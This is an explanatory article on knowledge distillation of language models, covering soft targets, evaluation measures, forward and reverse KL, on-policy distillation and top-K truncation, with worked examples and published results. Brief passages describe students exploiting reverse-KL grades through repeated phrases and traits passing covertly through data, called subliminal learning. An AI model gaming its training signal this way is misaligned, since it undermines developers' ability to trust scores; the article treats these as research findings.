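# Knowledge distillation: what passes from a teacher model to a student model

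## What distillation is and how its success is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the developer wants a student that runs faster or costs less while keeping as much of the teacher's ability as possible. AI companies routinely distill their own models to offer customers smaller and cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In the same post, Anthropic accuses three rivals of distilling its Claude models without permission.

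Distillation began with models that classify images and sounds. Most current work concerns language models, so it helps to understand first how they learn.

### How a model learns from a target

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, which form the model's next-token distribution. The model generates text by picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

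Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) so that the distribution moves towards a target. In ordinary training, the target gives probability one to the token that came next in a real text and zero to all the others. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy, −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the target probability of each token and *q* the model's. Its slope with respect to each logit is *q* − *p*. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.3, training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 0.7, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

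Nothing in this arithmetic requires the target to come from a human being. A developer can have the teacher write the text and train the student on it token by token, which is text distillation. Or the developer can run the teacher over some text and use its whole next-token distribution as the target at each position, which is probability distillation. (In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities correct it.)

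Few developers train a language-model student from scratch. A training run's initialization is the set of parameter values it starts with, which are either random or taken from an earlier model. A base model is a trained model that a developer turns into a teacher or a student by fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a much smaller and more specific body of data. Developers can fine-tune many models from one base model. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes families of specialist models, one each for competition mathematics, programming and following instructions, that share an initialization because they come from the same base model.

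### Compressed ensembles and soft targets

The idea dates from 2006, when Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published *Model Compression*. Many of the most accurate classifiers of the time were ensembles, which average the predictions of many models, and they were too large for many uses. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) describe the method as passing unlabelled data through the large model, recording its scores, and training a small model on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana point out that a student that learned to mimic its teacher perfectly would also make exactly the same mistakes.

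In their own experiments on a standard set of speech recordings, a small network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the correct labels. A mimic of about the same size, trained to copy an ensemble's scores, reached 21.6%. The mimic did better even though the ensemble itself had an error rate of 18.5%.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present name and an explanation. They observe that a photograph of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that this mistake is still many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. The teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers record which classes the teacher treats as similar, information that the label "BMW" does not contain.

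The trouble is that such probabilities sit so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. Ba and Caruana had got round this by matching logits directly. Hinton and colleagues instead divided the logits by a temperature, *T*, before the softmax:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of option *i* and *q*ᵢ is its probability. At *T* = 1 the formula is the ordinary softmax, and a higher *T* gives a flatter distribution. The teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the student uses *T* = 1 afterwards.

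An invented example with three possible tokens shows the effect. The text so far is "She poured the tea into a", and the teacher's logits are 6 for "cup", 3 for "mug" and 0 for "shoe". The student's logits are 6 for "cup" and 1.5 for each of the other two, so it favours "cup" but does not yet rank "mug" above "shoe".

| | cup | mug | shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target from written text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
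| Teacher, *T* = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Student, *T* = 1 | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Teacher, *T* = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, *T* = 3 | 0.691 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

Under the written target, "mug" and "shoe" are equally wrong. In the teacher's distribution, "mug" is twenty times as probable as "shoe", so the student can learn from a sentence with no mug in it that mugs are near-substitutes for cups. At *T* = 1, though, the student's error on "shoe" is under 0.01, and training barely corrects it. At *T* = 3, the error is about 0.064, more than seven times as large. The temperature changes how much each error counts but adds no information, since the logits stay the same.

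Raising the temperature does not always help. At very high temperatures, distillation becomes equivalent to matching the teacher's logits, including very negative ones that may be mostly noise. When Hinton and colleagues shrank their student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results.

Their neatest evidence that soft targets carry more than the examples do comes from handwritten digits. They removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because its built-in bias towards answering "3" was far too low. With that one number raised, it read 98.6% of them correctly. What it knew about threes had come from the probabilities the teacher attached to pictures of other digits. (They chose the correction by its effect on the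 test set itself, which flatters the figure somewhat.)

### Why so much distillation now uses written text

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a language model writes a sequence. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, so a student can't be trained to match the teacher's distribution over all of them. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) replaced that distribution with one likely output for machine translation. They trained a teacher, used it to translate the training sentences with beam search (a procedure that keeps a handful of promising partial sentences and extends each), and trained the student on those translations as if they were the correct ones. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) describes this as training on a synthetic dataset, meaning one that a model wrote.

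Later developers did the same for more practical reasons, and *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives two. The teacher and student may split text into different tokens, so that their distributions don't correspond. And the companies behind models such as GPT-4 sell access without releasing the parameters. Training the student on the teacher's text avoids both problems. Much of what is now called distillation is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset written by a model.

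### What developers want from it

Developers mostly use distillation to get cheap small models. Alibaba's Qwen team used it to build five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a sixth with 30 billion, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a later family that also handles images, credits distillation with "remarkably reduced costs and efforts", though this is the developers' assessment of their own method.

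How much distillation saves depends on whether the developer has to pay for the teacher. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a small mathematics model, notes that querying a strong commercial model and hosting an open one both cost money. On-policy distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, would have needed at least one additional server just to run the teacher. The team instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and put the total training cost at $26,000. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, gives a more general rule. If a teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a computing budget that grows with the size of the student. If the developer must first train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training generally works better.

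Another reason to distil is speed. The core of Anthropic's complaint is that a competitor can acquire abilities in a fraction of the time it would take to develop them. Developers can also use distillation to combine specialised skills, by training separate expert models and then distilling them into one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve such teachers, for subjects such as mathematics, coding, search and safety, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports more than ten for DeepSeek-V4. In these cases the student need not be smaller than its teachers.

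### Retention and gap closed

Suppose a teacher scores 80% on some test, and a student scores 20% before distillation and 65% after it. Did the distillation work well?

Suppose a teacher scores 80% and distillation raises a student's score from 20% to 65%. Retention is the student's final score divided by the teacher's, 65 / 80, or 81%. Gap closed is the student's gain divided by the teacher's initial lead, (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 75%. A student that started at 60% and also ended at 65% would have the same retention, but it would have closed only 5 of 20 points, or 25%. Retention is more useful to a buyer who wants to know how close the small model comes to the big one, and gap closed is more useful for judging what the training accomplished.

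The measures can differ widely in published results. Hinton and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten speech models into one. Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, define gap closed by the same formula but use the word distillation loosely. Their student receives a written file of advice drawn from comparing its behaviour with the teacher's, and its weights never change. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained two students to predict the products of chemical reactions, using worked explanations by a large open model, Kimi K3. All scores below are percentages. Retention for all the published cases, and gap closed for the speech and chemistry rows, are calculated from the published scores.

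| Case | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Retention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20 | 65 | 80 | 81% | 75% |
| Invented, stronger start | 60 | 65 | 80 | 81% | 25% |
| Hinton and colleagues, speech | 58.9 | 60.8 | 61.1 | 99.5% | 86% |
| Yuan and colleagues, spreadsheets | 28.0 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 90% | 85% |
| Yuan and colleagues, household tasks | 59.0 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 95% | 86% |
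| Aneesh and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 1.2 | 31.0 | 57.4 | 54% | 53% |
| Aneesh and colleagues, 27 billion parameters | 26.3 | 79.0 | 57.4 | 138% | 169% |

Retention can overstate how much a student gained from its teacher. The student on the speech task retained 99.5% of its teacher's score, but a model of the same size trained without a teacher would have retained 96%. Gap closed corrects for this, but it is unstable when the teacher's lead is small. The lead on speech was 2.2 points, so a chance difference of half a point in the student's score would move gap closed by 23 percentage points. Retention also gives credit for guessing. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, which is 31% retention if the teacher scores 80%.

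What the closed gap measures also depends on the "before" score. In the speech experiment, that score comes from an identical network trained on the same recordings without a teacher, so the 86% isolates what the teacher added. The chemistry students' starting scores come from models with no training on the task, and their training texts ended with the recorded correct product, so the gap they closed may partly reflect what they learned from those answers rather than from the teacher.

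The last row needs the most care, because a student that scores 138% of its teacher's score appears to be better at chemistry. The teacher, Kimi K3, was tested without training on this dataset, which often leaves out the reagent that drives a reaction. When the reagent was missing, Kimi K3 tended to conclude that no reaction occurs. The students had trained on 40,000 reactions recorded in the same way. Aneesh and colleagues found that the explanations themselves account for part of the larger student's margin, so familiarity with how the dataset records reactions doesn't explain all of it, but a ratio of two scores can't separate these effects.

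### Fidelity

Both measures compare total scores, so they don't show which questions a model gets right. For example, two students could each score 65 out of 100 when the teacher from the earlier example scores 80. Student A correctly answers 65 of the 80 questions the teacher got right, and gives the teacher's wrong answers on the other 20. Student B correctly answers 45 of those 80, plus all 20 that the teacher missed. If both students began at 20%, they have the same retention and the same gap closed. Yet A gives the teacher's answer on at least 85 of the 100 questions, while B may do so on only 45.

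Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the student gives the same output as the teacher, right or wrong. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measure it in two ways in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which the two models have the same first choice. The second, finer measure is the average KL divergence, Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*), where *p* is the teacher's distribution and *q* is the student's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. In the tea example, both models choose "cup", so top-1 agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence from teacher to student at *T* = 1 is about 0.04.

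Raw agreement is easily misread, because accurate models agree with one another whenever they are right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models that score 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%, even though neither was distilled from it. Their control is to train a second student in the same way from an independent teacher, then check whether the first student matches its own teacher any better than the second student matches that same teacher.

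They found it surprisingly hard to make a student copy its teacher. With a small network and simple handwritten digits, a student of the same design as its teacher reached over 99% agreement. With a larger network and photographs in 100 categories, agreement was far lower. The student and teacher again had identical designs, so the student's lack of capacity cannot be the explanation. In that experiment, more data raised agreement but lowered accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only when the two disagree, and was now becoming more like it. When the teacher was a stronger ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together.

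The link between a student's performance and its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with its teacher, is even looser for language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the average performance of the smallest improved by up to 10%. But they found no significant correlation between performance and fidelity on mathematics. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and gains when training data is scarce, but its teacher and student were the same kind of model, and their agreement never reached 100%.

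After two more rounds of training on its own correct answers, the smaller chemistry student scored 42.8% against Kimi K3's 57.4%, a retention of about 75%. But both models were right on only 27.5% of the reactions, and two unrelated models with those scores would overlap on about 25% by chance. The retention figure is therefore a poor guide to which reactions the student can handle.

A student can still inherit its teacher's errors, as Ba and Caruana warned. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies models that classify the sprays of particles from collider experiments, and compares each distilled student with the same student trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairings, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. But it also made far fewer mistakes on the background cases that the teacher had got right, so distillation was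 still worthwhile.

Researchers who shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely face the same problem. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced a count of "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right. These compressed models are altered copies of their originals, so a student trained as a separate network has, if anything, more room to differ from its teacher.

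### Skills and traits

So far this section has covered skills, which a test can measure by marking answers right or wrong. A trait is a behavioural tendency, such as a preference, a habit of style, or a readiness to give harmful advice. Traits also pass from teacher to student, whether or not the developer wants them to, and a test of skill may not detect them.

The smaller chemistry student learned to reconsider its reasoning less often, a change Aneesh and colleagues measured by counting phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Before training, every one of the student's answers contained such a phrase, compared with only 11% of the teacher's explanations. After training on those explanations, 13% of the student's answers did. By the gap-closed formula, the student moved 98% of the way to its teacher on this habit, while the same round of training closed 53% of the gap in accuracy.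 The count relies on a fixed list of phrases that nobody has yet checked against human judgement. The habit may also belong to these explanations more than to the teacher, because the researchers had asked the teacher for short answers in a set format and let it see the correct product as it wrote.

That habit was visible in the training text, but a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data that does not express it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In such cases, reading the data would not reveal the problem.

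## Choosing what the student learns from: text, probabilities or graded attempts

A developer must first choose between text distillation, probability distillation and on-policy distillation, in which the teacher's probabilities grade what the student writes. The choice affects which mistakes the student learns to avoid, how long the teacher has to keep running, and whether the developer needs access to more than the teacher's text.

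Each signal has its own loss, the quantity that training reduces. Below, *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's, both given the prompt and the response so far. The loss for a whole response is the sum or average of the losses at each position.

| Signal | Who writes the text | Usual loss at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Text distillation | The teacher | −log *q*(*y*), where *y* is the token the teacher wrote |
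| Probability distillation | The teacher or a person | Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*), over the whole vocabulary |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Σ *q* log(*q* / *p*), over the whole vocabulary |

The second formula is the KL divergence from teacher to student, or forward KL. The third swaps the two models and is called reverse KL.

### What a single written answer can teach

Text distillation seems wasteful because the student sees only one token where the teacher had a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush kept one translation of each sentence out of the many the teacher considered possible. For English to German, the translation built from the teacher's most likely word at each step held an average of 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

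A student translation model with 84 million parameters scored 14.7 before distillation on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, when it took its most likely word at each step. Training it to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on human translations raised the score to 15.4, while training it on the teacher's own translations raised it to 18.9. The teacher, with 221 million parameters, scored 17.7 when it chose words the same way and 19.5 with beam search.

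Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better to learn the region around the teacher's best answer than to use its parameters to model everything the teacher might have written. Consistent with this, the distilled student put 16.9% of its probability on a single translation, up from 0.9%. It also became much worse at predicting the human translations, and its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 8.2 to 22.7. It still translated better, so judging it by perplexity would have been misleading.

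Developers of reasoning models now usually sample the teacher's responses at random instead of searching for the most likely one. With enough samples, training on them has the same objective as minimizing forward KL, since each token appears in proportion to the probability the teacher gives it. But any one sample can push the student in the wrong direction, as Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*.

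Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the teacher writes A, the training target for A is 1, so the student's probability for A rises even though it is already too high. Only averaging over many samples brings it back towards 0.6. In long responses the exact same context rarely occurs twice, so the averaging has to be across similar contexts. Probability distillation avoids this problem by giving the student 0.6 as the target for A.

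### Forward and reverse KL

For the A, B, C example, natural logarithms give the two divergences in units called nats:

Forward KL = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.173 + 0.330 + 0 ≈ 0.157 nats

Reverse KL = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.230 − 0.110 + 0 ≈ 0.120 nats

The totals matter less than which tokens contribute most to them. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so its largest term is for B, which the student underrates. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability instead, so its largest term is for A, which the student overrates.

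A student that could match the teacher exactly would end up in the same place with either divergence. The direction matters when the student falls short. Imagine a teacher that gives 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one, and a small student that can manage only one of two imperfect distributions:

| | Good token 1 | Bad token | Good token 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
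| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| Student that spreads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student that commits | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL favours a student that spreads its probability over everything the teacher might generate, even if the student then writes the bad token a third of the time. This is because the penalty grows without limit as the student's probability for any of the teacher's possible outputs approaches zero. Reverse KL penalises the student lightly for leaving out a good continuation and heavily for writing something to which the teacher assigns low probability, so it favours a student that concentrates on fewer continuations.

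Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *MiniLLM* that this makes reverse KL the better choice for language models. A classifier chooses among a few labels, but an open-ended question has far more good answers than a small student can represent. If forward KL makes the student try to cover them all, the student will also give probability to text the teacher would almost never write.

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) found that summaries became less diverse as they moved gradually from forward to reverse KL. The summaries were often better when the student sampled at temperature 1, but the choice of KL made little difference when the student always picked its most likely token. Reverse KL did much better on instruction following, while a blend of the two did better than either on translation.

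Forward and reverse KL both work with text from either the teacher or the student, though reverse KL is now usually paired with student text. Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL in their basic on-policy method. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes matched mathematics experiments in which reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher on average. With responses of up to 4,096 tokens, however, the experiments also produced unusually narrow distributions and responses that grew far too long. The survey cites another study, on fixed text from the teacher, in which softening both distributions reversed the ranking of the two divergences. A developer therefore has good reason both to start with reverse KL for a small student and to test forward KL.

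### How small mistakes compound

A student trained only on the teacher's text always learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, the resulting context is unlike anything in its training, and further mistakes become more likely.

Length makes this much worse. Suppose a student writes one token in every thousand that its teacher never would. About 90% of its 100-token answers will contain no such token. Of its 5,000-token solutions, fewer than 1% will be free of them. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the first mistake doesn't make the next more likely.)

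Yan and colleagues looked for the effect in a student they had trained on long mathematical solutions. They gave it questions from its own training data and stopped each response at one and a half times the length of the teacher's. The student reached the limit more often when the teacher's solution was longer. A later version of the student reached it in about 15,000 of 50,000 responses. Length is a crude measure of divergence, since a long solution can be good, but the student had already seen an answer to each of these questions.

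Probability distillation on fixed text has the same weakness. The student gets more information about each position, but the positions still come from text it didn't write.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation lets the student write, so that it practises in the contexts it will actually encounter. The 2023 version by Agarwal and colleagues, generalized knowledge distillation, works like this:

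1. The developer sets a student data fraction, λ, between 0 and 1. At each training step, the student writes responses to a batch of prompts with probability λ. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed dataset.
2. The teacher processes the responses and produces its next-token distribution at every position.
3. The training program computes a divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions at each position and averages the results.
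4. It adjusts the student's parameters to reduce that average, and the updated student writes the next batch.

This is ordinary probability distillation at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 the student learns only from text it wrote itself. In either case, training stays stable because the update treats the text as fixed and ignores how changing the parameters changes what the student will write next.

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 million to 800 million. The students' gains were 2.1 times as large as those from older distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on arithmetic problems. On-policy training on 5% of the summarization articles, without reference summaries, beat probability distillation on the full dataset. On arithmetic, performance generally kept improving as the share of training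 text written by the student rose above 25%.

MiniLLM, from the same month, took a different approach using policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that makes a model's choices more or less likely according to the reward they lead to. Gu and colleagues wanted to reduce reverse KL over whole responses, so they gave each token credit for itself and everything that followed it. The method needed three fixes. They computed the immediate part of each reward exactly to reduce noise. They mixed the teacher's distribution into the student's during generation, with a weight of 0.2, to stop the student from drifting into repeated phrases. They also corrected for length, because the raw reward favoured short responses so strongly that the student began to give empty ones.

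Later methods mostly don't credit a token for its effect on later tokens. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain the tradeoff in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. Judging each token alone gives a biased but far less noisy estimate of the divergence over the whole response. If a response doubles in length, the upper bound on the variance grows fourfold when each token is judged alone and sixteenfold when every token is credited with the rewards of the whole sequence.

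Many developers now copy the version in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post Kevin Lu wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025. The student writes a response and records the probability it gave each token it chose. The teacher then processes the finished text once and returns its probability for each of those tokens. The reward for a token is log *p* − log *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. A standard reinforcement learning update then makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

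In the A, B, C example, the student's reward is ln 0.6 − ln 0.8, or −0.288, for writing A, +1.099 for B and zero for C. The student writes A 80% of the time and B 10% of the time, so its average reward is −0.120, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed. Training on this reward therefore has the same goal as using the full formula, but needs only one number from the teacher per token.

Grading each token can also show where a solution went wrong, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole response a single score. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a student answering a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The correct answer is none, but the student treats the question as plain arithmetic. The tokens that begin its errors in reasoning receive the largest penalties. The wrong final answer receives almost no penalty because it follows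 predictably from what the student had already written.

The student needs some preparation before on-policy distillation because it can earn a reward only for tokens that it sometimes writes. If it gave B a probability of one in a million, it would almost never write B and earn the reward, even if the teacher rated B highly. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with text distillation, which can introduce new tokens, and then uses on-policy distillation to choose among them.

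### How well it works, and at what cost

The best-known results come from AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics competition. The Qwen team compared two ways of improving a student already trained on its teacher's text. Thinking Machines Lab republished those figures, then ran its own test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model after first training it on 400,000 problems with written solutions. The lab reports the computation used in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations a computer performs.

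| Experiment | Method | AIME 2024 | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team, from 55.0% | Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU hours |
| Qwen team, from 55.0% | On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU hours |
| Thinking Machines Lab, from 60% | More text distillation, to 2 million prompts | About 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the student, 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher |
| Thinking Machines Lab, from 60% | On-policy distillation, about 150 steps | 70% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the student, 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher |

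Thinking Machines Lab estimates the saving over text distillation at 9 to 30 times. The lower figure applies when a developer already has the teacher's solutions, as the company did. The higher figure also counts the work of generating them.

Both figures overstate the overall saving. Nobody trained the student on 2 million prompts, so the comparison depends on a trend continuing. The saving also applies only to the improvement from 60% to 70%. The table's compute figures for text distillation are four times those for the first 400,000 prompts, so they appear to cover just the additional 1.6 million. Adding the first stage to both sides reduces the saving to about 3.4 times for a developer with ready-made solutions, or 4.4 times for one without. Ten points on AIME is also only three problems. Still, the Qwen team's experiment supports the same conclusion, with a higher score for a tenth of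 the GPU hours.

On-policy distillation can also transfer what another model learned through reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of that base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. The company estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation, but this helps only a developer who already has such a teacher. In a variation, the student came close to its teacher's AIME score after training on one problem, which it attempted 5,120 times.

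On-policy distillation can also restore some of the ability a model loses when it is trained on new material. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

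Text distillation was surprisingly bad at this kind of preservation. The company trained Qwen3-32B on its own responses, which in theory should have taught it nothing, but its ability to follow instructions still declined. This may be because each batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, so training on it shifts the model slightly, and the fixed responses then no longer quite match the model's new distribution.

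### When the grades mislead

Experiments by other researchers suggest that Thinking Machines Lab is too generous in calling reverse KL "unhackable". The lab's reason is that a low divergence always means the teacher assigns the student's behaviour a high probability. But Gu and colleagues had already seen students earn high scores with repeated phrases, and Fu and colleagues found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter student that had fallen into a loop. Once a sentence has appeared several times, another repetition really is the most likely continuation, so the teacher gives it a high probability. The grade measures only how well a token fits the text before it, even when that text is poor.

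Fu and colleagues describe a second weakness, an imbalance in rewards, that the A, B, C example also shows. The student received a negative reward whenever it wrote A, which was most of the time, and a large positive reward the few times it wrote B. They observed the same imbalance in a real run, where most tokens earned a negative reward and a small minority, including some filler words, drove the improvement. A third problem arises when the teacher and student split text into different tokens, because the teacher can then give a good word a low probability.

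How much the teacher's grades contribute is uncertain. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes an experiment that matched the ordinary method's result after replacing the teacher's scores on the least probable fifth of the student's tokens with a fixed penalty. Some of the benefit in that experiment may therefore have come from discouraging the student's own unlikely tokens, which requires no teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only when the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student.

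### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

One remedy for noisy grades is to compare the two models on more tokens than the one the student wrote. The full reverse KL compares them on the whole vocabulary, but it requires the teacher's probability for every token at every position. Developers often keep only K tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses K = 16 and drops the rest of the distribution.

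Fu and colleagues tested this with a student and teacher of the same size. At each position, they took the teacher's K most likely tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities to sum to one over that set, and computed the reverse KL over it. Gap closed is calculated from their average scores on five mathematics tests.

| | Average score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 28.2 | |
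| Grading the written token only | 36.4 | 29% |
| The same, ignoring troublesome special tokens | 40.7 | 45% |
| Comparing the teacher's top K tokens | 41.7 | 49% |
| Teacher | 56.0 | |

Most of top-K comparison's large apparent advantage over the basic method disappears once the training ignores special tokens, such as end-of-text markers, that the two models handle differently. The remaining one-point advantage equals less than two questions on one of the 30-question tests in the average. When the researchers trained the student on mathematics and a household simulation together, ignoring special tokens in both methods, the advantage was two points. The best of these students closed only about half the gap.

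The information lost to truncation depends on the loss formula. Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a developer keeps only A and B. If the loss is forward KL without rescaling, the student can minimize it by moving all its probability onto those two tokens, giving about (0.67, 0.33, 0). The student learns to give C no probability, though the teacher would write it one time in ten. With rescaling, the loss depends only on the ratio of the student's probabilities for A and B, so nothing directly restrains its probability for C, which could be far too high.

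In the extreme case, K = 1, training without rescaling pushes the student towards certainty about the teacher's first choice, whether the teacher gave it a probability of 0.95 or 0.3. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tried this on a small model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Every student's perplexity on general text rose to more than five times that of the untrained student. With rescaling, both distributions would consist of one token with a probability of one, so the loss would always be zero and the student would learn nothing.

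The developer also has to decide whether to keep the teacher's most likely tokens or the student's. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL*, a write-up of its training library, uses the teacher's for forward KL and the student's for reverse KL, because forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL by the student's. Reverse KL is mostly useful for catching tokens to which the student gives too much probability, and a list of the teacher's most likely tokens may leave those out. Fu and colleagues use the teacher's list with reverse KL despite this risk. To limit it, they stop the student from sampling its least probable tokens, which keeps the text closer to what the teacher might have written.

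### Getting more out of text

A developer who can't obtain the teacher's full probability distribution can still choose carefully which of the teacher's text the student trains on. Yan and colleagues call their approach distribution-aligned sequence distillation. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that splits text into different tokens than the teacher does.

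They first varied the teacher's sampling temperature. At 0.6, the teacher stayed close to its most likely solutions, which the student learned easily. At 1.0, it produced more varied solutions, which were harder to learn but more useful. Training the student on 50,000 low-temperature solutions and then 50,000 high-temperature ones worked best. That student scored 81.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 78.9% for one trained on 100,000 high-temperature solutions alone.

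Next they changed how they selected training solutions. They divided the distilled student's answers into sentences and compared each sentence's probability under the teacher and under the original student. Correct answers contained more sentences with a much higher probability under the teacher than under the original student, so they favoured training solutions with many such sentences. These sentences are also safer to learn from, because training on them is unlikely to push the student's probability above the teacher's. With 50,000 low-temperature solutions, this selection raised the AIME 2025 score from 71.9% to 74.2%.

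The last step borrows from on-policy distillation. The student begins a solution, the training program cuts it off at a random point, and the teacher writes the rest. The student then trains on the combined text to learn how to continue from its own beginnings. This mixed stage added little. In the full training run, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 47.4% to 74.0% after the low-temperature stage, 83.0% after the high-temperature stage and 83.3% after the mixed stage. In a smaller test, the mixed data raised the score by 0.6 points, but Yan and colleagues added 20,000 ordinary solutions at the same time and don't report their separate effect. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from well-chosen text, and there is little evidence that this method fixes compounding errors.

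### Access, computation and storage

The signals differ greatly in practice. The storage figures below are calculated for a billion tokens of training text and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, with two bytes for each probability and four for each token ID.

| Signal | What the developer needs from the teacher | When the teacher runs | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Its written responses | Once, before training | 4 GB |
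| Full distribution on fixed text | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | Before or during training | About 100 TB if saved |
| Top 16 tokens on fixed text | 16 probabilities per position | Before or during training | About 100 GB if saved |
| On-policy, written token only | Its probability for each token the student wrote | Throughout training | No lasting dataset |
| On-policy, full or top K | A full or partial distribution on the student's text | Throughout training | No lasting dataset |

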